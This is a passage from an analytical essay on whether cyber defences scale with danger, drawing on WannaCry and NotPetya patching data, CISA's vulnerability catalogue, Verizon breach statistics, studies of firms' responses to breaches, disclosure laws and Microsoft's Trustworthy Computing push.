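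WannaCry began spreading on 12 May, encrypting files and demanding payment to unlock them. Slashdot's *Almost All WannaCry Victims Were Running Windows 7* reports that nearly all the victims used Windows 7, for which a patch had been available for two months. Microsoft had given the patch for the older Windows XP only to customers who paid for extended support, and it released that patch to everyone else after the worst of the damage. Both Microsoft and the users therefore added defences in response to harm.

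NotPetya struck 46 days after WannaCry and used the same leaked exploit. By then, almost everyone who ran a company network had heard of WannaCry, and the fix was free. If visible harm were enough to produce a strong defence, few machines should still have been vulnerable to the exploit.

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. NotPetya could have caused more damage even if many machines had been patched between the two attacks. WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch" that stopped it after seven hours, so its damage was small for a worm of its kind. NotPetya entered companies through Ukrainian accounting software, as Intruder described, and then moved through their internal networks. Besides using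 the leaked exploit, it stole passwords from the machines it reached and used them to log in to others, including machines that had the patch.

A month after WannaCry, Shodan's *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure* counted 91,081 machines on the public internet that were still vulnerable. That was about 4 per cent of the 2.3 million file-sharing services Shodan could see, but many of these did not run Windows, so the share among Windows machines was higher. There is no matching count from before the attack, so the scans made at the time do not show how many owners had secured their machines.

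One sign of a reaction to WannaCry is the decline of DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the same leak. Shodan first found it on about 100,000 machines. That number dropped sharply when WannaCry appeared, and by mid-June about 16,000 were left. Some owners had removed the backdoor, and others had probably disconnected their machines or blocked access to them. The total number of exposed file-sharing services also fell after the attack, but it was soon rising again.

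After NotPetya, Elad Erez of the security company Imperva reported that his free scanning tool had found more than 50,000 vulnerable machines by 12 July. This count covers only machines that people chose to scan. Erez told Pindrop that awareness seemed to have risen "somewhat". In August, the consultancy Pivot Point Security (2017) said that perhaps one in ten Windows systems was unpatched in many of the organisations it tested. This is an informal estimate from a firm that sells such tests.

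If the one-in-ten figure is roughly right, most owners had patched within five months. But NotPetya needed only one unpatched machine to enter a network and could then use stolen passwords to spread to patched ones. A company that raised its patch coverage from 80 to 95 per cent might still have lost its whole network. For attacks of this kind, the third premise, that defence reduces harm enough, can fail even when patching responds strongly to danger.

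### Flaws that attackers are known to use

Famous worms are an unrepresentative sample, because a flaw that everyone patched in time would probably not have become famous. A better source is the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept since November 2021. CISA adds a flaw once owners have some way to fix it and there is evidence that attackers are using it. CISA reports that fewer than 4 per cent of known vulnerabilities have ever been used in attacks, so a listing is a much better guide to the likelihood of harm than a severity score.

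*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. The gap varied with the severity of the flaw. Edwards did the study for Bitsight, a security-ratings company that scans more than a million organisations from the outside. The table's median times for listed flaws come from Help Net Security's report on the study, *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate*.

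| Severity | Median repair time if listed | Speed compared with unlisted flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 137 days | 2.6 times as fast |
| High | 238 days | 1.8 times as fast |
| Medium | 517 days | About the same |
| All | 174 days | 3.5 times as fast |

The overall gap between listed and unlisted flaws is wider than the gap at any single severity level because a larger share of the listed flaws were critical (nearly 60 per cent, against 30 per cent of the unlisted ones). Comparing only the two overall medians therefore counts part of the effect of severity as an effect of the listing.

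Owners repair more dangerous flaws faster. Among listed flaws, they fixed critical ones nearly four times as fast as medium ones. Severity seems to matter much less when no attack is known. The ratios in the table imply that owners fixed critical unlisted flaws at most about one and a half times as fast as medium ones, though this figure is rough. A high score and a known attack together seem to make owners act far more urgently than either does alone, which fits Rescorla's observation that many administrators wait until an exploit is circulating.

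Owners also fixed flaws that criminals used for ransomware about 2.5 times as fast, on average, as other listed flaws with the same deadline. A ransomware victim loses its own data and working days, whereas a hijacked server may mostly harm other people. We would expect this difference if owners respond to their own losses, but Edwards did not test that explanation.

More dangerous flaws are clearly fixed faster, but this evidence can't establish whether the response is proportional to the danger. Severity scores only rank flaws, so a score of 9 does not mean three times the damage of a score of 3, and the scores can't be used to calculate a response elasticity. Fixes are also slow in absolute terms. Half of the critical flaws that attackers were already using stayed open for more than four and a half months after Bitsight first saw them.

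Edwards's scans covered only about a fifth of the catalogue, and only systems that face the internet. Some of the remaining cases are very old, such as Heartbleed. Owners of servers that still had it in 2023 met the deadline 0.44 per cent of the time. Machines like these lower the averages, and their owners may not be paying attention to them.

### A deadline without a penalty

CISA gives every listed flaw a repair deadline, recently three weeks in most cases. The deadline binds US federal agencies but is only advice for other organisations. On average, organisations fixed 40 per cent of listed flaws in time. Federal agencies fixed 63 per cent more of them in time than other organisations did. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, federal agencies met the deadline in about 54 per cent of cases and other organisations in about 34 per cent.

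The rule seems to have helped. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline. But they had to report their progress, and being answerable to another agency may have been enough, as it may be for companies in an industry association that expects its members to invest in safety. State and local governments, which the rule did not bind, appear to fix flaws more slowly.

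However, federal agencies differ from other organisations in more than this duty, and Edwards compared the two groups only after the rule existed. If the agencies were already faster in 2020, the rule may have added little. A stronger study would compare how much each group sped up after November 2021.

The effect of a deadline's length is even harder to isolate. Owners generally fixed flaws with shorter deadlines sooner, but CISA tends to set short deadlines for flaws that are urgent anyway, and those with a one-week deadline were nearly twice as likely to be used in ransomware attacks. Flaws with a six-month deadline were an exception, because owners fixed them sooner than expected for such a long deadline. Most were about two and a half years old when CISA listed them, so any routine update would have removed them. For these flaws, ease of repair probably affected speed more than urgency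 did.

A new listing also brings several changes at once. It announces that attacks are under way, attracts press coverage, creates a legal duty for some organisations and points to a remedy. Comparing federal agencies with other organisations gives some evidence about the effect of the duty, and comparing the two Heartbleed repairs gives some evidence about the effects of effort and certainty. There is no such comparison for publicity. To isolate its effect, researchers would need similar flaws that attackers exploited equally but newspapers covered unequally.

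### More repairs and a longer queue

Organisations were fixing listed flaws faster until 2024, but they slowed down in 2025. The 2026 edition of the yearly breach study by Verizon, the telecommunications company, covers more than 13,000 organisations. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), these organisations had completely fixed only 26 per cent of listed flaws, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

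Defenders were not necessarily making less effort. The median organisation had 16 listed flaws to deal with, up from 11, CISO Platform reported. Multiplying each number by the share completely fixed that year gives about four flaws in both years. This estimate is crude because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that a typical organisation could completely fix about four listed flaws a year and kept doing so as the list grew.

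The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion repair records for the study. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives totals that count each listed flaw on each customer's machine separately. The percentage for 2022 and the number still open in 2024 follow from those totals.

| Year | Cases (millions) | Still open after 28 days | Number still open (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
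| 2022 | 68.7 | 45% | 31 |
| 2024 | 295.8 | 27% | 80 |
| 2025 | 527.3 | 35% | 184 |

From 2022 to 2025, the number of cases grew 7.7-fold, and the number that customers closed within 28 days grew about ninefold. Although repairs grew slightly faster than the workload, the number of open flaws grew sixfold. As in the hospital example, a response can be fully proportional and still leave more residual harm each year. From 2024 to 2025, the workload grew by 78 per cent and repairs by about 59 per cent. If the workload stands in for danger, that is an elasticity of about 0.8, and at that rate the backlog more than doubled in one year.

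Workload is an imperfect measure of danger. The catalogue keeps growing and Qualys's customers may own more machines than before, so some of the increase does not reflect more attacks. The number of closed cases is also an imperfect measure of effort, because a single automatic update can close thousands. This may explain why the Qualys records show far more repairs while the Verizon figures show organisations completely fixing about as many flaws as before, since getting a patch onto most machines is much easier than getting it onto all of them.

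Some organisations patched before CISA listed the flaw, closing 63.7 million cases this way in 2025, 30 per cent more than in 2024. But these were only 12.1 per cent of all cases, down from 16.6 per cent, because the total grew much faster. Abbasi says these organisations use the same public information as everybody else and act on it sooner.

The first week matters most against a fast attacker, and first-week repair has got worse. VPNCentral's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* reports that Qualys found 63 per cent of critical flaws still open seven days after disclosure, up from 56 per cent. Verizon suggested that the data may show a "speed of light" for repair, a limit on how fast any process can go while people have to sort the flaws, approve the changes and schedule the downtime. Four years of data are weak evidence for such a limit, and Qualys sells the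 automatic repair that Abbasi recommends for overcoming it. The share still open after 28 days also fell by 18 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, so there was room to improve over a month, at least.

### AI discovery and the three-day deadline

AI was not the main cause of the slowdown in 2025. Help Net Security notes that Verizon's data come from before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Halstead and Righetti describe AI models in the second half of 2025 as good at finding flaws but weak at turning them into exploits. That changed sharply in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic. The 2025 figures therefore show that defenders had very little spare capacity even before AI began finding flaws in large numbers.

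The strain already affects the people who receive reports of new flaws. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes so many reports that some programmes that reward them have had to close, including the one run by cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data. Finding a flaw now takes little effort, but checking the report and writing, testing and installing a fix still take skilled people's time. AI could speed up those steps too, but we can't tell from the 2025 repair times whether it does.

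The time attackers leave defenders has shrunk from months to hours, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). A median repair time of 43 days would protect most organisations from an attacker who needs six months, as with Slammer, but hardly any from one who needs a day. Repair times would have to fall almost as fast as attack times to keep the period of exposure from growing, but they rose in 2025.

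CISA responded on 10 June 2026 with a new directive for federal agencies, warning in its announcement that AI may further shorten the time between the release of a patch and an attack (CISA, 2026). The directive ranks flaws by whether the affected system faces the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control the flaw gives them. Agencies must fix flaws with the worst combination of these factors within three days (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*).

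The directive gives agencies more time to fix less dangerous flaws. Paubox reports an analysis of one large agency in which only 1 per cent of flaws fell into the three-day group, while 60 per cent could wait for the next scheduled upgrade. This is a more direct attempt to match effort to danger than anything in the earlier record, because it directs limited labour to the flaws most likely to do harm. It also answers Schneier's complaint that administrators could not tell which patches mattered, provided that CISA learns of the attacks in time, although attackers may next use a flaw that nobody is known to be exploiting.

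The directive shows that officials can react to a danger before it has fully arrived, as Barnett expected of governments facing AI. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to meet the new deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its suppliers. Private companies don't have to meet the deadlines, but Inside Privacy quotes CISA's acting director as strongly encouraging them to do so.

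The three-day deadline is shorter than the three weeks CISA usually allowed before, but attackers tend to start using published exploit code within three hours. In its directive, CISA therefore also tells agencies to check, in the most serious cases, whether an intruder got in before they installed the patch.

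## How firms respond to their own breaches

Breached firms do react, but in most studies the measured reaction is modest and depends only loosely on how much damage the breach did. We might expect these firms to improve their defences more than firms that have only heard about breaches, because households bought the most flood insurance after a flood in their own community. An agency that finds an intruder while checking under CISA's new directive will likewise have suffered the harm itself instead of reading about it in a warning.

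### Broader protection after ransomware

Most firms probably had more security software in 2022 than in 2018, whether or not they suffered an attack in 2019. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of an attack from this general trend using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period.

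One study examined 102 American organisations that had publicly disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020. It matched each one with an organisation of similar size in the same narrow industry that was not on the list of victims. A commercial database showed which security products each organisation had in 2018, before the attacks, and in 2022, after them.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology divides security work into five functions: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering afterwards. Attacked firms had products for an average of 1.54 functions in 2018 and 2.42 in 2022, a gain of 0.88. Other firms went from 1.51 to 1.93, a gain of 0.42. The difference between these gains, a little under half a function, is the estimated effect of being attacked.

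| Average per firm | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Others, 2018 | Others, 2022 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions covered, out of 5 | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Core product types, out of 4 | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 0.64 |
| All product types, out of 12 | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 | 0.86 |
| Total products | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 | 1.51 |

The estimated effects come from a regression and differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded averages. The core products are firewalls, tools that control who can log in, protection for individual computers, and systems that collect and analyse security alerts. On average, only the attacked firms added core products.

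The estimated increase of 1.51 in total products was not statistically significant, but with only 204 firms the estimate is imprecise and also compatible with an increase of three. Hajizada and his co-authors consider the total less important than the range of functions, because a second firewall adds less than a firm's first tool for recovering lost files. The average victim in 2022 still had no product for more than half of the five functions.

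The method assumes that the two groups would have changed equally if no attack had happened. They looked alike in 2018, which supports the assumption, but one year of data cannot show whether they were already changing at different rates. A firm that was rapidly moving its business online might have attracted attackers and bought more security products anyway. Some comparison firms may also have hidden an attack, which would make the estimated effect too small.

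Difference-in-differences also removes any response that both groups share. If news of ransomware frightened every firm into buying protection, the effect would cancel out. Firms outside the victim group doubled their security products in four years, and some of this may be the advance defence that optimists expect. But the database classified products differently in 2022 and probably covered more of them, so the raw growth is hard to interpret.

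Attacked firms also moved towards large vendors and "platform" vendors, which sell several types of security product. Hajizada and colleagues think buyers prefer established names after an incident. Part of the shift looks like catching up, since attacked firms had fewer platform products than other firms in 2018 (0.76 against 1.04) and almost the same number in 2022 (7.31 against 7.25).

These comparisons show that firms respond to attacks. The study recorded only whether an attack happened, so it can't show whether a firm that lost $10 million responds more than one that lost $10,000.

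### Costlier breaches and higher spending

Shaikh and Siponen (2023), in *Organizational Learning from Cybersecurity Performance*, compared breaches by cost. They used a British government telephone survey from 2018 to 2020, in which 722 firms described their most disruptive breach of the past year. Each firm estimated the cost of that breach on a 12-step scale, from less than £100 to £5 million or more. Firms also reported what they had done since to prevent another breach, and one possible answer was increased spending on cybersecurity.

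Only 4.2 per cent of the firms, or about 30 of the 722, gave that answer. Each step up the scale of breach costs raised the odds of higher spending by about 27 per cent. If 4 per cent of firms raise spending after a breach that costs between £1,000 and £5,000, the estimate implies that about 12 per cent would do so after one that costs between £100,000 and £500,000, so a hundredfold increase in damage only triples the share of firms that respond.

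The survey recorded whether a firm had raised spending but not by how much, so a response elasticity can't be calculated from it. Firms with larger losses might have raised their budgets by much more than firms with smaller ones. Still, on these figures most firms would not increase spending even after a breach that cost hundreds of thousands of pounds.

Who discovered the breach may also matter. When an outsider such as a bank or customer found it, each step up in cost raised the odds of higher spending by about 69 per cent, compared with 12 per cent when the firm found it. Shaikh and Siponen attribute the difference to firms learning, when they miss a breach, that their own monitoring is poor. If so, managers respond to what they learn about their defences as well as to the money they lost.

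The evidence for this difference is weak. Shaikh and Siponen report a p-value of 0.044, apparently from a test that counts only results in the direction they predicted. A test that allows for either direction gives about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Their "outsider" group also included breaches that came to light because they disrupted the business, and managers could spend more because of the disruption itself.

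The survey evidence has other limits. Telephone respondents had to guess what the breach cost and might not have known about the budget. The main analysis used only 496 firms, because the statistical method could not handle groups in which no firm had raised spending. Most of the breaches were minor, with a typical cost between £500 and £5,000. A firm may reasonably respond to a breach of that size by changing passwords or training staff, which may not require a larger budget.

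Firms may also answer differently when asked about their plans. CrashPlan's *Only 49% of companies to increase cyber budget after a breach* (2025) gives a far higher share of firms raising their budgets than the British survey, though CrashPlan sells data recovery and the figure comes from a news headline. CrashPlan's security chief, Todd Thorsen, suggested that some victims blame complicated systems rather than low spending and decide to simplify them. Removing an unnecessary system can make a firm safer even if it saves money, and a study of budgets would miss it.

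### Hiring security staff, lawyers and publicists

Job advertisements show which problems a breached firm wants to solve. In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (a 2022 working paper, published in *MIS Quarterly* in 2025), Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted advertisements for security workers as substantive responses, which deal with the weakness that let the attackers in. They counted advertisements for lawyers and public-relations staff as symbolic responses, which deal mainly with the aftermath. They compare the difference to that between a burglar alarm and a sticker that says the house has one.

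The working paper combines about 200 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2020 with public records of breaches. It compares 1,435 breached organisations with more than 87,000 that had no recorded breach, over the six months before and after each firm's first breach became public. Breached firms became 2.1 percentage points more likely to advertise a security job in a given month. The increase was 1.3 points in the first three months after the breach became public and 3.4 points in the next three.

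Firms in the breached group advertised at least one security job in about a quarter of all months, so the 2.1-point rise is a relative increase of roughly 8 per cent. The likelihood of advertising a legal or public-relations job also rose by 2.1 points, from a similar starting level. On average, then, firms increased their search for people to manage the consequences about as much as their search for people to prevent the next breach. Calling the legal hiring "symbolic" is a little unfair, because the law requires firms to notify their customers and someone has to ensure that they comply.

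Several checks suggest that the breaches caused the extra hiring. Advertisements for unrelated jobs did not increase, so the firms were not simply growing. Firms that had suffered hacking or card fraud became 3.6 percentage points more likely to advertise security jobs, while firms that had lost laptops or paper files advertised no more of these jobs than before. The new security jobs were mostly for analysts and administrators, not network architects, and Bana and colleagues take this as a sign that firms were trying harder to detect attacks than to prevent them.

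Job advertisements are an incomplete measure of defence. A firm might fail to fill a post it advertises, or pay an outside company to do the work without advertising. Bana's team doubts that outsourcing hides a large response, because earlier studies found little evidence that firms spend heavily on security after breaches, and a firm that outsources still needs somebody in-house who understands the work.

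The estimated effect on hiring was similar whether the analysis used each firm's first breach or its largest. This is a weak test of whether hiring rises with severity, because for many firms the first breach was also the largest.

Public attention made a larger difference. After breaches that sharply increased media coverage, firms became 6.6 percentage points more likely to advertise security jobs, while advertising for legal and public-relations jobs did not change significantly. After breaches that drew little coverage, advertising for both kinds of job rose slightly. Measuring attention by Google searches gave almost the same result, with a 6.0-point rise for security jobs after heavily searched breaches.

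Among breaches of up to a million records, the number of records lost had almost no correlation with the number of news articles, so two firms could lose similar amounts of data and face very different pressure to improve. But reporters may write more about firms that were obviously careless or that lost sensitive data, and those firms may have had more to fix.

If publicity does drive the response, a breach that goes unnoticed will produce less defence than an equally harmful one on the front page.

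### What a breach costs the firm

Whether these responses are too small depends partly on what a firm learns from a breach. *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018) sets out a simple model in which a firm that already knows how likely attacks are and how much they cost loses money when one succeeds but learns nothing new, so it should repair the damage and otherwise carry on as before. In this model, a firm should strengthen its defences only if the attack makes it think that future attacks are more likely or more harmful than it had believed.

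A weak response to a breach is not always a mistake, since even optimal spending leaves some chance of one. On this view, a breach should change a firm's defences only if it changes how much danger the firm perceives. Boards' behaviour suggests that attacks do change perceptions. Kamiya's team studied attacks on American public companies between 2005 and 2014 and found that victims became more likely to have their boards oversee risk, and that they cut the share of the chief executive's pay that came as a bonus. *The Role of Director IT Expertise in the Lifecycle of Cybersecurity Breaches*, which covers public firms from 2010 to 2021, likewise found that companies added directors with computing expertise after an attack.

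Investors give managers a mixed signal about how much attacks matter. Kamiya and colleagues found that victims' shares returned an average of 0.76 per cent less than expected in the three days around the announcement of an attack. The fall was significant only when attackers took personal financial information, such as card or social security numbers, and in those cases it averaged 1.12 per cent. Sales also grew more slowly for three years after attacks of this kind, mainly at large firms and retailers.

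A fall of 0.76 per cent came to about 439 million dollars per company because the companies were so large. If such a company had a one-in-a-hundred chance of an attack each year, its shareholders' expected loss would be over 4 million dollars a year, enough to justify a fair amount of security. The loss may fade, however. Bana's group cites a 2019 review that put the usual short-term loss at 0.3 per cent and found that it shrank within days. But *Corporate Governance, Social Responsibility, and Data Breaches* (Lending, Minnick and Schorno, 2018) reports returns 3.5 per cent below expectations over the year after a breach.

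Managers can reduce the loss in market value by choosing when to announce a breach. Foerderer and Schuetz (2022), in *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, studied American announcements from 2008 to 2018 and used the *Wall Street Journal* to measure how busy the business news was each day. Firms announced about 4 per cent more breaches on days when they could predict unusually heavy news, and the pattern was stronger for severe breaches. An announcement cut the median firm's market value by 347 million dollars on an average news day, compared with 85 million on a busy day.

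Firms seem to have moved only a small share of announcements to busier news days, so timing cannot explain most of the weak response. But they do this most often with severe breaches, which should put the most pressure on a firm to improve. In the Technical University of Munich's summary of the research (TUM 2022), Schuetz said that companies that hide breaches behind other news also spare other companies from public pressure to strengthen their security.

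Customers seem unlikely to punish a breached firm either. In 2014, thieves stole the details of an estimated 56 million payment cards from Home Depot, an American home-improvement chain. The breach affected every store, so *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared 188 stores that had a Lowe's, a rival chain, within three miles with 114 that did not. If customers were angry enough to leave, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more business than the others.

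Hydari and colleagues found no such loss in the 11 weeks after the news broke. Their sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a drop of around 16 per cent, but their estimate for visits is more precise and makes a drop of more than about 5 per cent unlikely. The comparison would miss customers who bought less at every Home Depot. It also relies on debit-card purchases through one bank, so it provides little evidence about people who paid in other ways.

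Reputation may suffer only after the worst breaches. A study by FDD (2020), an American think tank, looked at 43 firms and found that measures of brand strength and familiarity rose by 13 to 22 per cent after an average-sized breach. They fell by 14 to 18 per cent after 11 of the largest breaches. The sample is tiny, and reading about a breach may itself make people more familiar with the brand. If the pattern holds, though, firms have little reason to fear a breach unless it is very large.

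Much of the remaining cost falls on people whose data the firm has lost. Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, cites an estimate that identity theft cost American consumers more than 15 billion dollars in 2014, or about 1,300 dollars per incident. Not all of that theft began with a breach, and victims often cannot tell which company lost their details. Pang and Vance (2025), in *Breached and Denied*, study a less obvious harm, that lenders may turn down victims' mortgage applications. These harms are externalities, so they do little to raise the firm's security budget.

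### More spending, fewer new projects

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Data Breach on IT Investment*, compared breached firms with similar firms and found that breached firms spent more intensively on information technology (IT) but started fewer new IT investments. The more intensive spending fits the idea that organisations learn from failure, while the reduced number of new investments fits "threat rigidity", a tendency to become cautious and stick to familiar routines when under threat.

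Firms whose culture stressed quality increased their spending more, while those whose culture stressed innovation cut back less on new investments. Wang and colleagues measured IT investment in general, so the increase may include replacement computers and other things that do little for security.

Other research also suggests that firms become more cautious after a breach. Singh, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Data Breach Disclosures on R&D*, followed 355 American public companies from 2004 to 2024 and found that they spent a smaller share of sales on research and development after disclosing a breach. The decline was larger in high-technology firms and smaller in service firms and those with a high market value. According to *Data breaches and corporate liquidity management*, breached firms also hold more cash and invest less.

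Cancelled projects are hard to classify as defence. Delaying a new online service is defensive investment if the company gives up the benefit to avoid creating another way in for attackers, but it is only further damage if the company delays because the breach has used up its money. Some new projects would also have replaced old and insecure systems, so cancelling them could leave the firm more exposed. The cash is easier to classify, because it helps a firm survive the next breach but does nothing to prevent it or to help the customers whose data is stolen.

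### Breaches at other firms

When a danger could do irreversible harm, it matters most whether people act after seeing others suffer. Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance: Evidence from Data Breaches*, studied companies that had not suffered a breach but whose peers had. These companies later reported fewer material weaknesses in their internal controls, the procedures meant to keep a company's accounts reliable, and the result held for IT weaknesses alone. The companies were also more likely to have a cybersecurity expert in top management.

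This is encouraging for the optimists, because the companies acted on a warning without suffering the damage themselves. But good accounting controls are only indirect evidence of good security, and a new executive may not bring a larger budget. Ashraf also does not compare these companies' response with that of the breached firms, so it is unclear whether firms, like households after a flood, respond less to others' losses than to their own.

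Some peers of breached firms prepare to absorb a breach instead of preventing one. *Cybersecurity breaches and cash holdings* reports that companies hold more cash after a breach at a similar firm, and that suppliers do the same after an attack on a major customer. These companies evidently see the danger as closer than before, but the extra cash does not make their systems harder to breach.

Competition can also make a rival's breach less of a warning. *Information security breaches and IT security investments* found that when a firm announces a breach, investors expect its competitors to gain, presumably by taking some of its business. Investors also expect competitors to benefit when a firm announces new security spending, because the whole network becomes safer. A manager who shared these expectations might see a rival's breach as an opportunity and its security spending as a free benefit.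 But these are investors' expectations, and Ashraf's results suggest that at least some managers draw a different lesson.

### Laws that make firms disclose breaches

Firms can learn from one another's breaches only if they hear about them. In 2002, California passed the first American law requiring companies to tell customers when someone had accessed their personal data without authorisation. Every other state had followed by 2018. Legislators hoped that customers would protect themselves against identity theft and that fear of public shame would make firms improve their security.

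Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, examined records of the web-server software that 213,810 American companies used. Older software was a reasonable sign of neglect, because firms that ran it were more likely to suffer a breach. After California's disclosure law, companies headquartered there used software that was 1.8 to 2.8 per cent newer than it would otherwise have been.

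In one comparison, the difference was about ten days, for software that was on average well over a year old. Software at the companies with the 1,000 most popular websites became about a month newer. Murciano-Goroff calls the overall effect modest. His estimate may be somewhat low, because the law also covered companies elsewhere that had Californian customers, and some of these were in his comparison group. Firms may also have made improvements that can't be seen from their web servers.

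Many state laws excuse a firm from notifying customers of a breach if the stolen data was encrypted. Murciano-Goroff cites earlier work by Miller and Tucker, which found that firms encrypted more in states with this exemption. The exemption gives managers a specific way to avoid sending customers an embarrassing letter, which may motivate them more than a general fear of bad publicity. However, encryption protects the data without keeping intruders out.

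Studies of broader measures are more favourable to breach-notification laws. Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, found that firms became more likely to increase their cybersecurity investment after a state passed such a law. Investors also began to treat the firms as less risky, though the change was smaller for firms that had already taken action. Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, found that firms under these laws were more likely to appoint executives who specialised in IT and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

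Hydari and colleagues are more sceptical. If customers keep shopping at a breached store, they argue, firms have little to fear from disclosure and the laws may achieve nothing. One case study cannot settle that, because managers may still fear lawsuits, investigators and newspapers, and may overestimate how many customers would leave. The Home Depot result casts doubt on whether the laws work through the loss of customers, but Ashraf and Sunder, as well as Kim's team, offer some evidence that firms respond anyway.

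Researchers disagree about whether state breach notification laws led to fewer breaches. Kim and colleagues found a significant reduction, especially among firms that relied heavily on sensitive customer data. Greenwood and Vaaler, in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. Both studies used a difference-in-differences design that relied on states passing their laws in different years.

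Breach disclosure laws are hard to evaluate because they change how many breaches become public. Suppose a state's firms suffer 100 breaches a year and disclose 30 of them. A new law cuts the number of breaches to 80 but raises the share disclosed to 60 per cent. The public count then rises from 30 to 48, although firms have become safer. A study that does not correct for this will underestimate the law's effect.

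## Whether added security spending reduced the harm

Security spending protects people only if it stops attacks, whatever prompted it. The best evidence that it can do so comes from Microsoft. Code Red and several other worms spread through Windows machines in 2001. In January 2002, the company's chairman, Bill Gates, wrote a memo that made security its top priority. He asked for products as reliable and secure as electricity, water and telephone services, according to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022).

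### Microsoft's response to the worms

In February 2002, Microsoft stopped writing new Windows code and had its engineers look for flaws in the existing code. The halt involved more than 8,500 engineers and cost at least $100 million (Abreu 2002, *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln*). Most of that cost was lost programming time (Fisher 2002, *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*). The halt lasted nine weeks and delayed the next server version of Windows.

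Microsoft had selfish reasons to pay for the pause. *What security push?*, a post from CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, says that repeated flaws were eroding the company's reputation. A Microsoft employee had told the writer that responding to a single major flaw often cost close to $1 million. If that second-hand figure is right, the pause would have paid for itself by preventing about 100 such flaws, even without counting customers' losses.

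Microsoft then turned the emergency review into a routine, which Lipner and Howard (2005) describe in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*. Designers work out how an attacker might threaten each component, automatic tools scan the code for common errors, and testers feed the program invalid data to see whether it fails. A separate team reviews the product before release. By March 2005, the company was making the process mandatory for any software that connected to a network, handled personal data or was likely to be used in organisations.

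The early results looked good. Microsoft issued 40 security bulletins rated "critical" or "important" for Windows 2000 Server in its first 320 days, and nine for Windows Server 2003 in its first 320 days. It issued 13 bulletins for its database software in the 15 months before a security overhaul and three in the 15 months after. The new version of IIS, the web server that Code Red had exploited, needed one bulletin in its first two years.

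Microsoft was assessing its own products, however. Its *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) explains that the company had added a fourth severity rating after Windows 2000 came out, so it had to re-rate the older bulletins to make the comparison. One bulletin can also cover several flaws, and outside researchers may have spent less time on a new product with fewer users. Lipner and Howard themselves called it premature to claim conclusively that the process had made Microsoft's software safer. Even a real fall in the number of flaws need not reduce damage in proportion, because a worm can spread by exploiting a single flaw.

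### Protection for people who do nothing

For ordinary users, the change in default settings mattered more. Windows XP launched in 2001 with a firewall, which blocks unrequested traffic from the internet, but Microsoft left it off by default. In August 2003, the Blaster worm infected unpatched machines without their users doing anything. Microsoft decided within days to ship XP with the firewall on, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft to Change Windows XP Firewall Defaults in Wake of Blaster Worm* (2003).

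Most existing users got the change a year later, in a large update called Service Pack 2. CISA's *Security Improvements in Windows XP Service Pack 2* (2004) notes that the update turned on the firewall in almost all configurations. It also made automatic updates the default.

New defaults protect people who never think about security. About a third of the servers in Rescorla's study seemed to have owners who would not fix them even during an attack. Windows users who behaved this way were exposed before Service Pack 2, but afterwards they were protected unless they turned the defences off. They no longer had to perceive the danger or pay for protection themselves, as long as Microsoft did both. Rescorla saw a similar effect on a smaller scale when a hosting company updated all its customers' servers at once.

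A supplier can also spread the cost over many computers. Windows Update served about 300 million computers by 2006, so the $100 million pause cost about 33 cents per computer. Owners who would hardly pay a dollar to stop their machines from attacking Amazon might not have minded 33 cents, and nobody had to ask them. Because most machines got the protection together, the change also avoided the problem in Kunreuther and Heal's model, in which nobody wants to be the first to invest.

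Automatic updates shortened the response lag as well. In *Planet Scale Software Updates*, Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and colleagues studied the requests that computers sent to Microsoft's update service. Before Service Pack 2, users mostly updated by hand. Afterwards, computers checked for updates about every 18 to 22 hours, or soon after they were switched on if they had missed a check. Of the internet addresses that contacted the service over three days in January 2006, about 80 per cent did so on the first day.

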